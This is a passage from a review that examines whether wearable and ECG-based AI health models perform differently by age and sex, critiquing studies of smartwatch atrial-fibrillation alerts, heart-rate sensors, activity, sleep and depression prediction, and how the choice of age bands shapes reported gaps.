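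Patel and colleagues suggest that their sex gaps were small because the data contained similar numbers of women and men. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, tested whether this balance matters. They pretrained a model on 983,200 ECGs without diagnoses, then trained it to detect weak pumping using data from men only, women only or both, with the same number of recordings each time. They tested it on 4,300 women and 4,663 men.

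| Training data | AUROC in women | AUROC in men |
|---|---|---|
| Men only | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Women only | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| Both | 0.875 | 0.880 |

The model trained only on men did better in women than the model trained only on women. That difference may well be due to chance. The published intervals are 0.005 to 0.021 wide, but a test set of 4,300 people, about 10% of whom have the condition, would normally give one about 0.04 wide. Even so, a large effect of leaving out one sex would have shown up in the table. For this task at least, balanced training data doesn't seem necessary for similar results in women and men, although the pretraining may have helped.

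### Recordings that a watch can't classify

Smartwatch ECG software often can't classify a recording. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* combined published studies and found that this happened with 15% of recordings (95% interval 11% to 20%). The share was 20% for the Apple Watch and 16% for the Withings ScanWatch. Causes include noise and heart-rate limits. Apple's software doesn't classify a recording if the heart rate is below 50 or above 150 beats per minute, and Withings sets its upper limit at 100.

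Unreadable recordings may be concentrated among older people. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies for the Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* lists a Withings study of 258 people in which the average age was 78.8 for those with unreadable recordings, 74.3 for those with atrial fibrillation and 61.8 for those with a normal rhythm. Only about 16 people appear to have had unreadable recordings.

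Leaving out recordings that the software labels "noise" or "other" can make a watch look much better. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* describes a study of 262 people with a ScanWatch, possibly the same study. Sensitivity for atrial fibrillation was 77.0% with these recordings included and 96.3% without them. If older people have more of these recordings, an audit by age that leaves them out could miss a real gap.

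Published accuracy figures for watch ECGs also depend less on women's results than on men's. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation* covers 11 Apple Watch studies with 4,241 participants, only 28% of whom were women.

### Irregular-pulse alerts

Watches can also use PPG to look for atrial fibrillation, by checking whether the time between pulses is irregular. The largest studies are now several years old. The Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 people with an average age of 41, and 42% were women. The Fitbit Heart Study enrolled a similar number, with a median age of 47, and 71% were women. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, Apple's software alerted 0.52% of participants overall and 3.2% of those aged 65 or over, while Fitbit's alerted 1% and 3.6%.

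Atrial fibrillation is more common in older people, so they should get more alerts, but a higher alert rate doesn't show whether the software is more or less accurate for them. To check accuracy, researchers mailed ECG patches to people who had received an alert. In the Apple study, 450 people returned usable patches. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* reports that 86 of them received another alert while wearing the patch, and the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation in 72. That gives a positive predictive value of 84%, and *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables* gives a 95% interval of 76% to 92%. With only 14 false alarms, a split by age and sex would have been very imprecise. The equivalent predictive value for Fitbit was 98.2%.

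Only people who received an alert were given a patch, so neither study could count missed cases. As *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* points out, this design can't measure sensitivity or specificity, and a similar Huawei study had the same limitation. People aged 65 or over made up only 1.8% to 12.1% of participants in the three studies. But predictive value is calculated only from people who received alerts, so this age group affects it more than those shares suggest. In the Fitbit study, roughly four in ten of the 1,057 people who wore a patch were 65 or over.

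The Fitbit researchers found detection to be fairly consistent across age groups, according to *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies*. This is mildly reassuring, but atrial fibrillation is more common in older people, so predictive value should rise with age if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Similar predictive values could therefore mean that specificity is somewhat lower in older people, and they don't measure how many cases the watch misses.

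Missed cases could matter quite a lot. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* tested the watch's alerts in people with a history of atrial fibrillation and found few false alarms but only modest sensitivity.

### A gap in heart-rate agreement but not in error

*PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between women and men on one metric and no significant difference on three others. The study tested watches from Apple, Fitbit, Garmin and Samsung on 58 people, 31 of them women. Participants rested, pedalled a stationary bicycle at varying intensity and rested again, while a chest strap recorded an ECG as the reference standard. The comparison by sex used 184 measurements, each summarising one watch on one person.

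The table gives each metric's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the sexes did not really differ.

| Metric | Result by sex | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | Lower in women | 0.004 |
| Mean absolute error | No significant difference | 0.437 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | No significant difference | 0.648 |
| Average signed error | No significant difference | 0.228 |

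The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how closely two sets of readings agree, relative to how much the readings vary. Roughly,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V}{V + E}$$

where *V* is the variance of the true heart rate (the square of its standard deviation) and *E* is the average squared error of the watch. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose a watch has an average squared error of 25 in both women and men. If the men's heart rates have a standard deviation of 20 beats per minute during the test, their ICC is 400 / 425 = 0.94. If the women's have a standard deviation of 10, their ICC is 100 / 125 = 0.80. The watch is equally accurate for both, and the women's ICC is lower only because their heart rates varied less.

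The ICC can also differ between two groups whose heart rates vary equally and whose mean absolute errors are the same, because it depends on squared errors. Suppose one group has errors of +3, −3, +3 and −3, and the other has errors of +6, −6, 0 and 0. Both have a mean absolute error of 3 and an average signed error of 0, but the average squared error is 9 in the first group and 18 in the second. If heart rates in each group have a standard deviation of 15, the ICC is 0.96 in the first and 0.93 in the second. A gap in the ICC alone could therefore mean that women get occasional large errors, or just that their heart rates cover a narrower range. The mean absolute error is more informative for a wearer who wants to know how far off a reading is likely to be.

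The ICC gap may also be less certain than its p-value suggests. Most people contributed measurements from several watches, but the test treated all the measurements as independent. In the worst case, where all the watches on one person agree with the ECG to the same extent, the 184 measurements carry only as much information as 58 independent ones, and the p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.1. Kostrna and colleagues checked their skin-tone results with a model that accounts for repeated measurements, but they don't report such a check for sex. None of the four watches had a significant sex difference when tested separately. The ICC was also lower in people with more body fat, and the comparison of women and men did not adjust for body fat.

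The ICC also fell slightly with age (a correlation of −0.21), while the other three metrics did not change significantly. But participants were 23 on average and none was over 50, so the study provides no evidence about older adults.

Classification metrics can conflict in the same way. When Hsieh and colleagues trained their model on both sexes, the AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.875 in women and 0.880 in men. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages positive predictive value over different levels of sensitivity, was 0.433 in women and 0.596 in men. Like predictive value, this area would be lower in women if the condition were less common in women.

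### Heart rate from a sensor under the mattress

Ballistocardiography measures the tiny body movements that each heartbeat causes. In *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network–Based Algorithm for Heart Rate Measurement*, Chokalingam, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that makes the sheet, tested an under-mattress sensor sheet on 205 people in India and the United States. The mean absolute error was 2.77 beats per minute in women and 2.33 in men.

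Chokalingam and colleagues describe this as equally good performance. A difference of 0.44 beats per minute is too small to matter for most purposes, but the error is 19% larger in women, and the study gives no interval or test for the difference. Its figures are based on about 70,000 individual readings, many from the same people, so they look more precise than they are.

The sensor's detection rate, the share of readings for which it produced a heart rate, differed more by age than its error did. The detection rate was 92% at ages 18 to 25 and 80% at 55 and over, while the mean absolute error was similar in the two groups (2.35 and 2.64). An audit of errors alone would have missed the larger difference. Age may not be the cause, however, because the intensive-care patients were older on average than the healthy volunteers, who were all under 60. The detection rate was 81% in the patients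 and 92% in the volunteers.

Earlier reviews of heart-rate accuracy add little about age or sex. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) summarised 42 reviews, five of which compared heart-rate accuracy between groups of people. Those five found differences related to heart conditions, cystic fibrosis, body weight and skin colour. The summary's literature search dates from February 2023.

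### Sleep apnoea, blood oxygen and blood pressure

In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during sleep. The Apple Watch uses its accelerometer to monitor for signs of it, and alerts the wearer if breathing disturbances are elevated on at least half of the nights measured in a 30-day period. Apple (2024) validated the alert in a study that enrolled 1,499 people, 56.5% of them women, with an average age of 46. The reference standard was a home sleep test on at least two nights. Sensitivity for moderate or severe apnoea was 66.3% (95% interval 62.2% to 70.3%), and specificity was 98.5% (98.0% to 99.0%).

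Apple describes sensitivity and specificity as "comparable" by age and sex but publishes no figures for any subgroup, so readers can't tell how large any differences are. For an earlier test on 2,542 people, Apple lists sex, but not age, among the characteristics that had no significant effect on performance.

Figures for each sex would also need a breakdown by severity. The watch detected 89% of severe cases but only 43% of moderate ones. If 70% of the women with apnoea had moderate cases, sensitivity in women would be

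$$0.7 \times 43.4\% + 0.3 \times 89.1\% = 57\%$$

If only 30% of the men with apnoea had moderate cases, sensitivity in men would be 75%. The gap would then be 18 points even if the watch worked equally well for women and men with equally severe apnoea.

There is much less evidence by age and sex for pulse oximetry, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, and for cuffless devices that estimate blood pressure. Kaplan and colleagues set out to collect accuracy results for both measurements, but report no differences by age or sex for either. Apple's hypertension feature doesn't fill this gap, because it gives an alert rather than a blood-pressure reading.

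### Consistent and isolated findings

| Finding | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| ECG models often rank older adults less well | Clear declines for heart failure, structural disease and weak pumping; the opposite for a narrowed aortic valve | Fairly consistent, but depends on the condition |
| ECG models rank women and men about equally well | Most AUROC gaps are 0.02 or less, some favouring women and some men | Consistent |
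| Devices fail to give a result more often in older people | One small watch study and one mattress-sensor study | Suggestive |
| A heart-failure model ranks young Black patients less well, especially women | The Stanford study | Isolated |
| An ECG model has lower specificity in women | The aortic-valve study | Isolated |
| Watch heart rates agree less well with an ECG in women | One metric out of four, in 58 mostly young adults | Isolated and uncertain |
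| A mattress sensor has slightly larger heart-rate errors in women | One company study, without an interval | Isolated and uncertain |
| Irregular-pulse alerts have similar predictive value at different ages | The Fitbit study, which could not count missed cases | Isolated |
| Sleep-apnoea alerts work comparably by age and sex | Apple's statement, without figures | Not possible to check |
| Blood oxygen and cuffless blood pressure by age and sex | No clear results | Unknown |

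## What gaps appear in movement, sleep and mood sensing?

Auditors of heart models can usually check the output against an ECG or an ultrasound scan. Models of movement, sleep and mood often have weaker reference standards, such as camera images, diaries and questionnaires. A performance gap can then come from errors in the reference as well as in the model.

### Activity recognition

Detecting moderate-to-vigorous activity from accelerometer data is a common task in activity recognition. Many studies define such activity as anything that uses at least three times the energy of resting. *Machine and Deep Learning for Detection of Moderate-to-Vigorous Physical Activity* (Zi, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies of this task and averaged their results by age.

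| Participants | Studies | Mean F1 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 60 | 20 | 85.8% | 91.7% |
| Adults aged 60 and over | 6 | 72.3% | 89.9% |

The gap is 13.5 points in F1 but only 1.8 points in accuracy, because accuracy also counts true negatives, which are common when people are inactive most of the time. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 windows from each of two age groups, with 100 active ones per group. In the younger group, it detects 86 active windows and raises 14 false alarms. In the older group, it detects 72 and raises 28. Errors double and F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.72, but accuracy falls only from 97.2% to 94.4%.

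F1 can also exaggerate a gap, because it depends on how much activity there is to detect. A model with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an F1 of 0.86 if 30% of windows are active, but 0.74 if 10% are. If the older volunteers were less active, their F1 would be lower even if the model recognised their activity equally well. Sensitivity and specificity by age would help to show whether this contributed to the gap, but Zi and colleagues extracted only F1 and accuracy.

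The two averages also come from different studies, which varied in method as well as participants' age. The studies set the threshold for moderate activity at 2.8 to 3.9 times resting energy use and cut the signal into windows of 1 to 60 seconds. Among studies of children and adolescents alone, F1 ranged from 53.5% to 98.9%. With so few studies behind one of the averages, differences between studies could easily produce a 13.5-point gap.

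At most five of the six studies of older adults can have contributed to that average, because one reported neither F1 nor accuracy. For another study, Zi and colleagues averaged separate F1 scores for moderate and vigorous activity. This lowers the score when a model confuses the two, although both belong to the category it is supposed to detect. The review also gives the average as 72.3% in the results but 77.9% in the discussion. The higher figure would reduce the gap to about 8 points.

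The age gap is probably larger than it looks, because all six studies of older adults took place in laboratories, while several studies of younger adults used recordings from daily life. Across the whole review, mean F1 was 8.5 points higher in laboratories, yet older adults still had the lower average. The review gives decent reason to suspect a gap by age, but it did not test for one.

A comparison within one study avoids most of these problems. In *ActiNet*, Acquah, Chan and Doherty (2025) trained a neural network on CAPTURE-24, a dataset of 151 people from the Oxford area who wore a wrist accelerometer for about a day. Sleep diaries and a chest camera that took a picture every 20 to 40 seconds provided the reference labels. The model labels each 30-second window as sleep, sedentary, light activity or moderate-to-vigorous activity. Acquah and colleagues tested it on people whose data they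 had left out of training, and saw no noticeable difference in performance between women and men or between four age bands.

They based this on comparing confusion tables, without a statistical test. The oldest age band also starts at 53. According to Zi and colleagues, 22.5% of CAPTURE-24 participants were that old, which is about 34 people with ages up to 91, so there must be even fewer over 75.

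By a rough calculation, a test with 34 people could miss a large drop in F1 for one label. The model's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the four labels, was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between participants. The 95% interval for a difference between the oldest band and everyone else would extend about 4 points in each direction. If F1 for moderate-to-vigorous activity fell by 13.5 points in the oldest band and the other three labels were unaffected, macro F1 would fall by only 3.4 points, less than that margin. The confusion tables show each label separately, but only 5% of all windows were moderate-to-vigorous, and 16 participants had none. ActiNet's result makes a very large gap in people over 53 less likely, but it doesn't contradict the review.

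Acquah and colleagues also report that their model outperformed an older one in every age band and in both sexes. This helps someone choose between the two models, but both could still work less well in older people than in younger people.

*Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior* (Naito, Izawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Fitbit's errors depend on age and sex. For a week, 51 heart patients in Japan, with an average age of 78, wore a Fitbit on the wrist and a research accelerometer at the waist. Between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., the Fitbit recorded 62 more sedentary minutes than the accelerometer (95% interval 51.5 to 72.5). Neither age nor sex had a significant effect on this error.

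Naito and colleagues note that the study was too small to detect subgroup differences reliably. It also had few younger people for comparison. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that wrist trackers overestimate sedentary time in healthy adults too, so the 62 minutes may have little to do with age.

### Step counts and falls

Step counters have improved a lot, according to *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* (Hogue, Khoury and colleagues, 2026), a review of 47 studies. Between 2015 and 2017, most wrist trackers tended to undercount steps, especially at low speeds or outdoors, with errors from under 2% to over 26%. Errors in steady walking are now commonly below 5%.

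These results are broken down by device and type of walking, not by age. Older people walk more slowly on average, so a tracker that misses slow steps will tend to undercount theirs, but this is a reasonable inference rather than a measured gap between age groups. The 5% figure also applies to steady walking and may not hold for short or shuffling steps around the house. An audit could separate the effects of age and speed by counting steps at several fixed speeds in each age band.

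For fall detectors, the available data are a bigger problem. Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* that datasets usually contain falls imitated by younger people, because it isn't safe to ask older people to fall. An auditor could split such a dataset by age and still learn almost nothing about how well the detector works for the people who need it most, who are older and fall by accident.

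Yfantidou and colleagues give a reason to distrust results from imitated falls, but they don't measure how much worse detection is in real falls, so the size of any gap is unknown from their work. Measuring it would take many wearers. If 100 older people each fell about once a year, a three-month study would record about 25 falls. A detector that caught 20 of them would have a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 91%.

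### An early audit of activity predictions

*Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* mainly examines a model that predicts how many steps someone will take the next day, which an app could use to set a personal goal. The data came from MyHeart Counts, a US study in which 50,000 people took part by phone app and 4,920 shared basic activity data such as steps. Men outnumbered women by about five to one. Yfantidou and colleagues looked for bias at seven points, from how the data came about to how people use the finished model. They compared women with men and people aged 65 or over with younger people, and also split participants by ethnicity, body mass index and four health conditions.

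They used the disparate impact ratio, which for sex is the share of women the model predicts to be highly active divided by the corresponding share of men. Values between 0.8 and 1.25 are acceptable by a common rule of thumb.

This ratio doesn't measure accuracy. If 35% of women and 50% of men really are highly active the next day, a perfect model has a ratio of 0.7 and fails the rule. The model's overall mean absolute error was 1,087 steps, but the comparison between groups used the ratio. The ratio is still relevant to one kind of harm, because an app that learns from past behaviour could keep giving women lower goals. Yfantidou and colleagues acknowledge that whether this is unfair or sensible depends on what the goals are for.

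In the recorded data, women were somewhat less likely than men to be highly active, while the two age groups did not differ significantly. The model's predictions largely reproduced the difference between women and men, even when sex was not an input. Some of the widest disparities were among people aged 65 or over with diabetes, so an audit by age alone could easily have missed them.

Yfantidou and colleagues then adjusted the model's last layer separately for each group to personalise it. Accuracy did not improve noticeably, and the disparities mostly grew. In the most extreme case, the version for people with diabetes predicted low activity for all of them, including those who were active.

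The reference step counts may have been less accurate for women. Watch data were available for 46% of men and 28% of women, and phones miss steps when people aren't carrying them. A model could therefore predict women's recorded steps perfectly and still underestimate how much they walk.

The audit also included a smaller dataset, LifeSnaps, where the model showed no statistically significant differences. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because the dataset had only 71 participants, and Yfantidou and colleagues suggest that the small sample may explain the result. Later audits have gone further by comparing each group's predictions with a reference standard.

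### Freezing of gait

People with Parkinson's disease sometimes find that their feet stop moving while they are trying to walk. This symptom, freezing of gait, often causes falls. In *On the Bias, Fairness, and Bias Mitigation*, Odonga, Esper and colleagues (2025) audited models that detect freezing from sensors on the legs or lower back. They used four public datasets of patients performing tasks that tend to provoke freezing, such as turning on the spot or walking through a doorway.

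Software cut the recordings into windows of 3 or 4.5 seconds. Two models then classified each window: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a neural network. Odonga and colleagues tested the models only on patients left out of training, and repeated this ten times with different splits. They divided each dataset at its median age, which was 66 in one and 69 in the other three.

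They used two fairness metrics. The demographic parity ratio (DPR) takes the share of windows that the model flags in each group and divides the lower share by the higher one. The equalised odds ratio (EOR) does the same for sensitivity and for the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, and keeps the smaller result:

$$\text{EOR} = \min\left(\frac{\text{lower sensitivity}}{\text{higher sensitivity}},\ \frac{\text{lower false-positive rate}}{\text{higher false-positive rate}}\right)$$

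Odonga and colleagues counted anything below 0.8 as unfair, a threshold taken from US rules on hiring discrimination. The neural network's results were as follows.

| Dataset | Women | Men | DPR, sex | DPR, age | EOR, sex | EOR, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphnet | 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| De Souza | 16 | 19 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| DeFOG | 14 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
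| tDCS FOG | 12 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Every value is below 0.8, and the random forest was even less fair on average. These numbers are hard to interpret as gaps in performance.

The DPR has the same weakness as the disparate impact ratio. If the women in a test group freeze 20% of the time and the men 10%, a perfect detector has a DPR of 0.5. Odonga and colleagues describe the DPR as a check for consistent F1 scores, but their formula uses only the share of windows the model flags.

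The EOR does compare predictions with the reference standard, but like any ratio of small error rates, it can look alarming on its own. Specificities of 99% and 97% are enough to give 0.33. Both metrics also divide the lower value by the higher one, so they don't show which group had the worse result. A table of sensitivity and specificity for women, men and each age group would have been much more useful.

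Chance also lowers both ratios. A test split of Daphnet contains only three or four patients, so the result for "women" may come from one woman. Patients vary a lot in how often they freeze, so two groups this small will rarely match. Random differences cannot push either ratio above 1, so they lower the average even if the model is unbiased.

This could explain why tDCS FOG, the largest dataset, has the highest value in every column. Odonga and colleagues attribute these high values to the diversity of its patients. They also suspect that the ratios for sex are lowest on average because the data include few women. But De Souza has almost as many women as men, and its ratios for sex are lower than those of tDCS FOG, where only 19% of patients are women.

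The published intervals don't resolve this because they only measure how much the results vary when the same patients are split differently, and leave out the uncertainty from having so few patients. The study therefore compared the ratios with a threshold of 0.8 without testing whether they were lower than chance alone would make them.

Odonga and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the differences. The table shows the average change across the four datasets and across sex, age and disease duration.

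| Method | Model | Change in DPR | Change in EOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group | Random forest | −0.152 | +0.074 |
| Adversarial debiasing, one attribute at a time | Neural network | −0.011 | −0.002 |
| Adversarial debiasing, all attributes together | Neural network | +0.018 | +0.006 |
| Pretraining on other freezing datasets | Random forest | −0.020 | −0.013 |
| Pretraining on other freezing datasets | Neural network | +0.027 | +0.039 |
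| Pretraining on everyday movement | A different neural network | +0.022 | −0.017 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict a patient's sex or age from the first network's internal values, while the first learns to make that prediction harder. It had little effect here. Using a separate threshold for each group made the DPR considerably worse, perhaps because thresholds that balanced the groups in the training patients didn't balance them in new patients.

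Pretraining the neural network on other freezing datasets worked best and also raised F1 by 0.026. The average DPR still reached only 0.48 for sex and 0.53 for age. Odonga and colleagues call the improvement significant, but only one of the 16 changes in the two ratios by sex or age has intervals that don't overlap, and it comes from Daphnet, which has ten patients.

The last method used data from about 100,000 people who had worn a wrist sensor for a week. The abstract reports a DPR gain of 0.039 for this method, but the detailed results show a gain of 0.022. The method also used a different type of network, so even the smaller gain may not come from the extra data.

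The study provides good evidence that none of these methods reliably equalises a freezing detector's results, but much weaker evidence about how large the original gaps by age and sex were.

### Sleep

The simplest sleep models only distinguish sleep from wakefulness. ActiNet includes sleep as one of its four classes, and its estimates of total sleep were off by an average of 0.24 hours (about 14 minutes). The finding of no noticeable difference by age or sex also covers its sleep label, but again with only about 34 people aged 53 or over and no test of the differences. The reference sleep and wake times also came from participants' own diaries, which can miss time spent lying awake.

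Sleep staging, which divides the night into wakefulness, light sleep, deep sleep and rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, is harder. The usual reference standard is a sleep-laboratory recording that includes brain activity. CAPTURE-24 has no such recordings, so ActiNet's results can't show whether staging works equally well at different ages.

Overall accuracy is as misleading for sleep trackers as it is for a watch that never gives an alert. A tracker that labels every minute in bed as sleep is 90% accurate for someone who sleeps for 90% of that time and 75% accurate for someone who lies awake for a quarter of it. Older people tend to be awake more at night, so the tracker would be less accurate for them, even though it never detects wakefulness at any age. Reporting sensitivity for each stage, including wake, in each age band would avoid this problem.

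Data from older people alone can't reveal a gap by age either. In *Longitudinal Multimodal Sensing of Physical Activity and Well-Being in Older Adults*, Di Martino, Campana and colleagues (2026) followed 66 people with an average age of 73, using a smartwatch and an under-mattress sleep tracker. Their models predicted whether the next day would be active with a macro F1 of about 65%, and classified sleep apnoea into three levels of severity with a macro F1 of about 50%. Di Martino and colleagues write that models trained on younger people often fail in older ones. That may well be true, but their study had no younger group to test it with.

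### Depression and anxiety

Phones record where their owners go and when they unlock the screen, and software can estimate sleep from the gaps in use. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, tested whether two weeks of such data could identify depression in 650 US adults with Android phones. The reference standard was the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms over the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more counts as clinically significant depression. Each person contributed six two-week samples, and 46% of the samples met that threshold.

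The best model had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.52 among men, lower than among women. When a model is this weak, the performance gap between the sexes can't be large, but the model can still treat groups differently. Adler and colleagues checked for this with a version of the cross-group AUROC that compares one group with everyone else.

| Comparison | Probability of a correct ranking | 95% interval |
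|---|---|---|
| Depressed people aged 18–25 above healthy people of other ages | 0.50 | 0.46–0.52 |
| Depressed people aged 65–74 above healthy people of other ages | 0.67 | 0.62–0.73 |
| Healthy people aged 65–74 below depressed people of other ages | 0.46 | 0.40–0.50 |
| Depressed men above healthy women | 0.52 | 0.49–0.55 |

The second and third rows together show that the model tends to give older people higher scores whether or not they are depressed, although the second row alone would suggest that it works best for the oldest group. With a shared threshold, the model would correctly flag more of the older people with depression, but it would also give false alarms for more of those without it.

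Older and younger participants may also have differed in income or employment, so Adler and colleagues repeated the comparison with covariate adjustment to account for such differences. Healthy people aged 65 to 74 still scored 0.02 higher than healthy people aged 18 to 25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.04. One possible reason is that heavy morning phone use was associated with less depression in the youngest age group and more in the oldest.

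The study tested the difference by age, but only 22 participants were 65 to 74. The intervals in the table come from reshuffling the same 650 people 100 times, so they understate how much results could vary with new people. If about ten of the 22 had depression, a standard formula would put the interval around 0.67 at roughly 0.48 to 0.86.

The low overall performance is probably not specific to this dataset. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* reports high accuracy in a uniform group of students, but results only slightly better than chance in a varied sample from across the United States. Performance was low in every demographic group, so equal performance would mostly mean that these models work poorly for everyone. Training separate models for more uniform groups helped little.

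A South Korean study, *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), tested its models more directly for gaps by age and sex. The researchers collected two weeks of phone data from 95 adults aged 19 to 54. Clinicians rated each person's depression and anxiety at the start and end, and the models predicted whether each rating would rise, fall or stay the same. The table shows the results for anxiety.

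| Metric | Aged 27 or under | Over 27 | p-value | Women | Men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% | 0.12 | 53% | 67% | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. Kim and colleagues shuffled the group labels 2,000 times, so that "younger" and "older" became random groups of the original sizes, and retrained the models after each shuffle. In 12% of the shuffles, the random groups differed in accuracy by at least as much as the real ones. The same method would have shown how low the freezing-of-gait ratios fall by chance.

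The data are too imprecise to support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the differences reflect random variation. With 48 people in one age group and 47 in the other, a rough 95% interval for the 20-point gap in accuracy runs from about −1 to 39 points, which is consistent with either no gap or a very large one.

Even a real gap in accuracy might not come from the phone data. The models also used each person's initial anxiety rating, and without it their overall accuracy fell from 65% to 53%. Always predicting "no change" would have been right for 49% of participants. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the initial ratings and on how many people in each group stayed the same, while the AUROCs were almost equal.

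Anxiety ratings two weeks apart are also quite different from the moment-to-moment stress that some watches estimate from skin conductance or heart rate, so the small difference in AUROC between women and men here is not evidence that stress scores work equally well for both.

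## Which age bands and sex categories should be compared?

In the South Korean anxiety study, the "older" group was everyone over 27. In the freezing-of-gait audit, the cutoff was 66 or 69, depending on the dataset. Both teams split their samples roughly in half, which gives two groups of similar size but has little to do with the ages at which bodies or sensor signals might change.

Larger projects also use different age bands. *OpenMHC* splits participants at 40, their median age. Apple's hypertension study compares people under 60 with those aged 60 or over. For Apple's behaviour model, Erturk and colleagues used three bands of similar size, the oldest starting at about 50. All three put people over 75 in a band with much younger people.

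### How the cut-point changes the gap

Suppose a hypothetical watch detects 90% of hypertension cases in people up to age 70 and a smaller percentage in older people. A study tests it on 1,000 people with hypertension.

| Age | People with hypertension | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 36–39 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 40–49 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| 50–59 | 250 | 225 | 90% |
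| 60–69 | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| 70–74 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| 75–79 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80 and over | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The same 1,000 people give very different gaps under different schemes.

| Cut-points | Sensitivity below the last cut | Sensitivity in the oldest band | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (OpenMHC) | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| 36 and 50 (Apple's behaviour model) | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| 60 (Apple's hypertension study) | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
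| 75 | 89% | 54% | 35 points |

Many readers would dismiss a gap of 4 or 5 points, even though the watch misses almost half of the cases in people aged 75 or over. Splitting the data at age 60 produces a larger gap but understates the share of cases the watch detects among people in their sixties. It detects 90% of cases in that group, compared with 82% among everyone aged 60 or over.

The result also depends on the mix of ages within a band. If the study had recruited twice as many people aged 70 or over, sensitivity in the 60-and-over band would be 78%, and the gap would grow from 8 points to 12 without any change in the watch.

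A separate band for people over 75 contains only 70 cases, so its estimate of 54% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 66%. Even the top of that interval is far below 89%.

### Bands or a curve

Equal-sized bands give each group a similar number of people, but their boundaries depend on the ages of the people in the sample. In the behaviour-model study, the oldest band for pregnancy starts above 33 because the comparison group included only women under 50. Cases can also be unevenly spread across the bands, and most of that study's heart-failure cases were in the oldest band.

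An auditor can instead fix the bands in advance, based on clinical risk or the device's intended users. Fixed bands allow comparisons between studies and with outside data, such as the University of Utah estimates of undiagnosed hypertension in adults under 30 and adults aged 60 or over. However, some bands may be nearly empty.

Fixed age bands help only if a paper uses the same ones throughout. Apple's validation paper uses 18–39, 40–59 and 60 or over for the development data; under 55, 55–64 and 65 or over for the validation participants; and under 60 and 60 or over for comparing performance. Readers can work out that about 287 of the 1,863 people analysed were 65 or over, but not how many were 60 or over, the older group in the performance comparison.

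The third option is to treat age as a continuous variable. For sensitivity, the analyst takes everyone with the condition and models the log-odds of an alert as a function of age:

$$\log\frac{s(a)}{1 - s(a)} = f(a)$$

Here *s*(*a*) is the sensitivity at age *a*. Fitting the same model to people without the condition gives specificity. If *f* is a straight line, the result can be badly wrong. A line fitted to the 1,000 cases above, with each person placed near the middle of their band, gives a sensitivity of 83% at age 65 and 72% at age 83, where the true figures are 90% and 40%. The line correctly shows a decline but spreads it over all of adult life.

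A spline avoids this by joining several short curves smoothly at chosen ages, called knots, so sensitivity can stay flat until 70 and then fall. It uses each person's exact age, so people aged 59 and 60 aren't put in separate groups. But the analyst has to choose the knots, and the curve is imprecise at the oldest ages because it depends on few people there, here 20 cases aged 80 or over. A reasonable compromise is to report fixed bands in the main table and use a curve to check whether sensitivity changes within any band.

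### Why the results can't choose the bands

Suppose a watch's true detection rate is 90% at every age, and an audit covers eight age bands with 30 cases in each. The chance of seven or more missed cases in a given band is 2.6%. The chance that this happens in at least one of the eight is 19%.

An analyst who notices the worst band, makes it a subgroup and applies an ordinary test will get a p-value of about 0.03. That figure would be right only if the analyst had picked the band before seeing the results. Moving the edges of the band or merging it with a neighbour gives chance even more opportunities. (Testing many bands chosen in advance needs a correction as well, but a simpler one.)

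Choosing age bands after seeing the results can also hide a real gap. An analyst who sees 54% sensitivity in people over 75 could merge them into a 60-and-over band and report 82%. Apple ruled this out by specifying its subgroups in advance, although it attached no statistical hypotheses to them. An unexpected result in a band that wasn't specified in advance is still worth following up, but testing it properly requires new participants.

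### Missing and "other" sex

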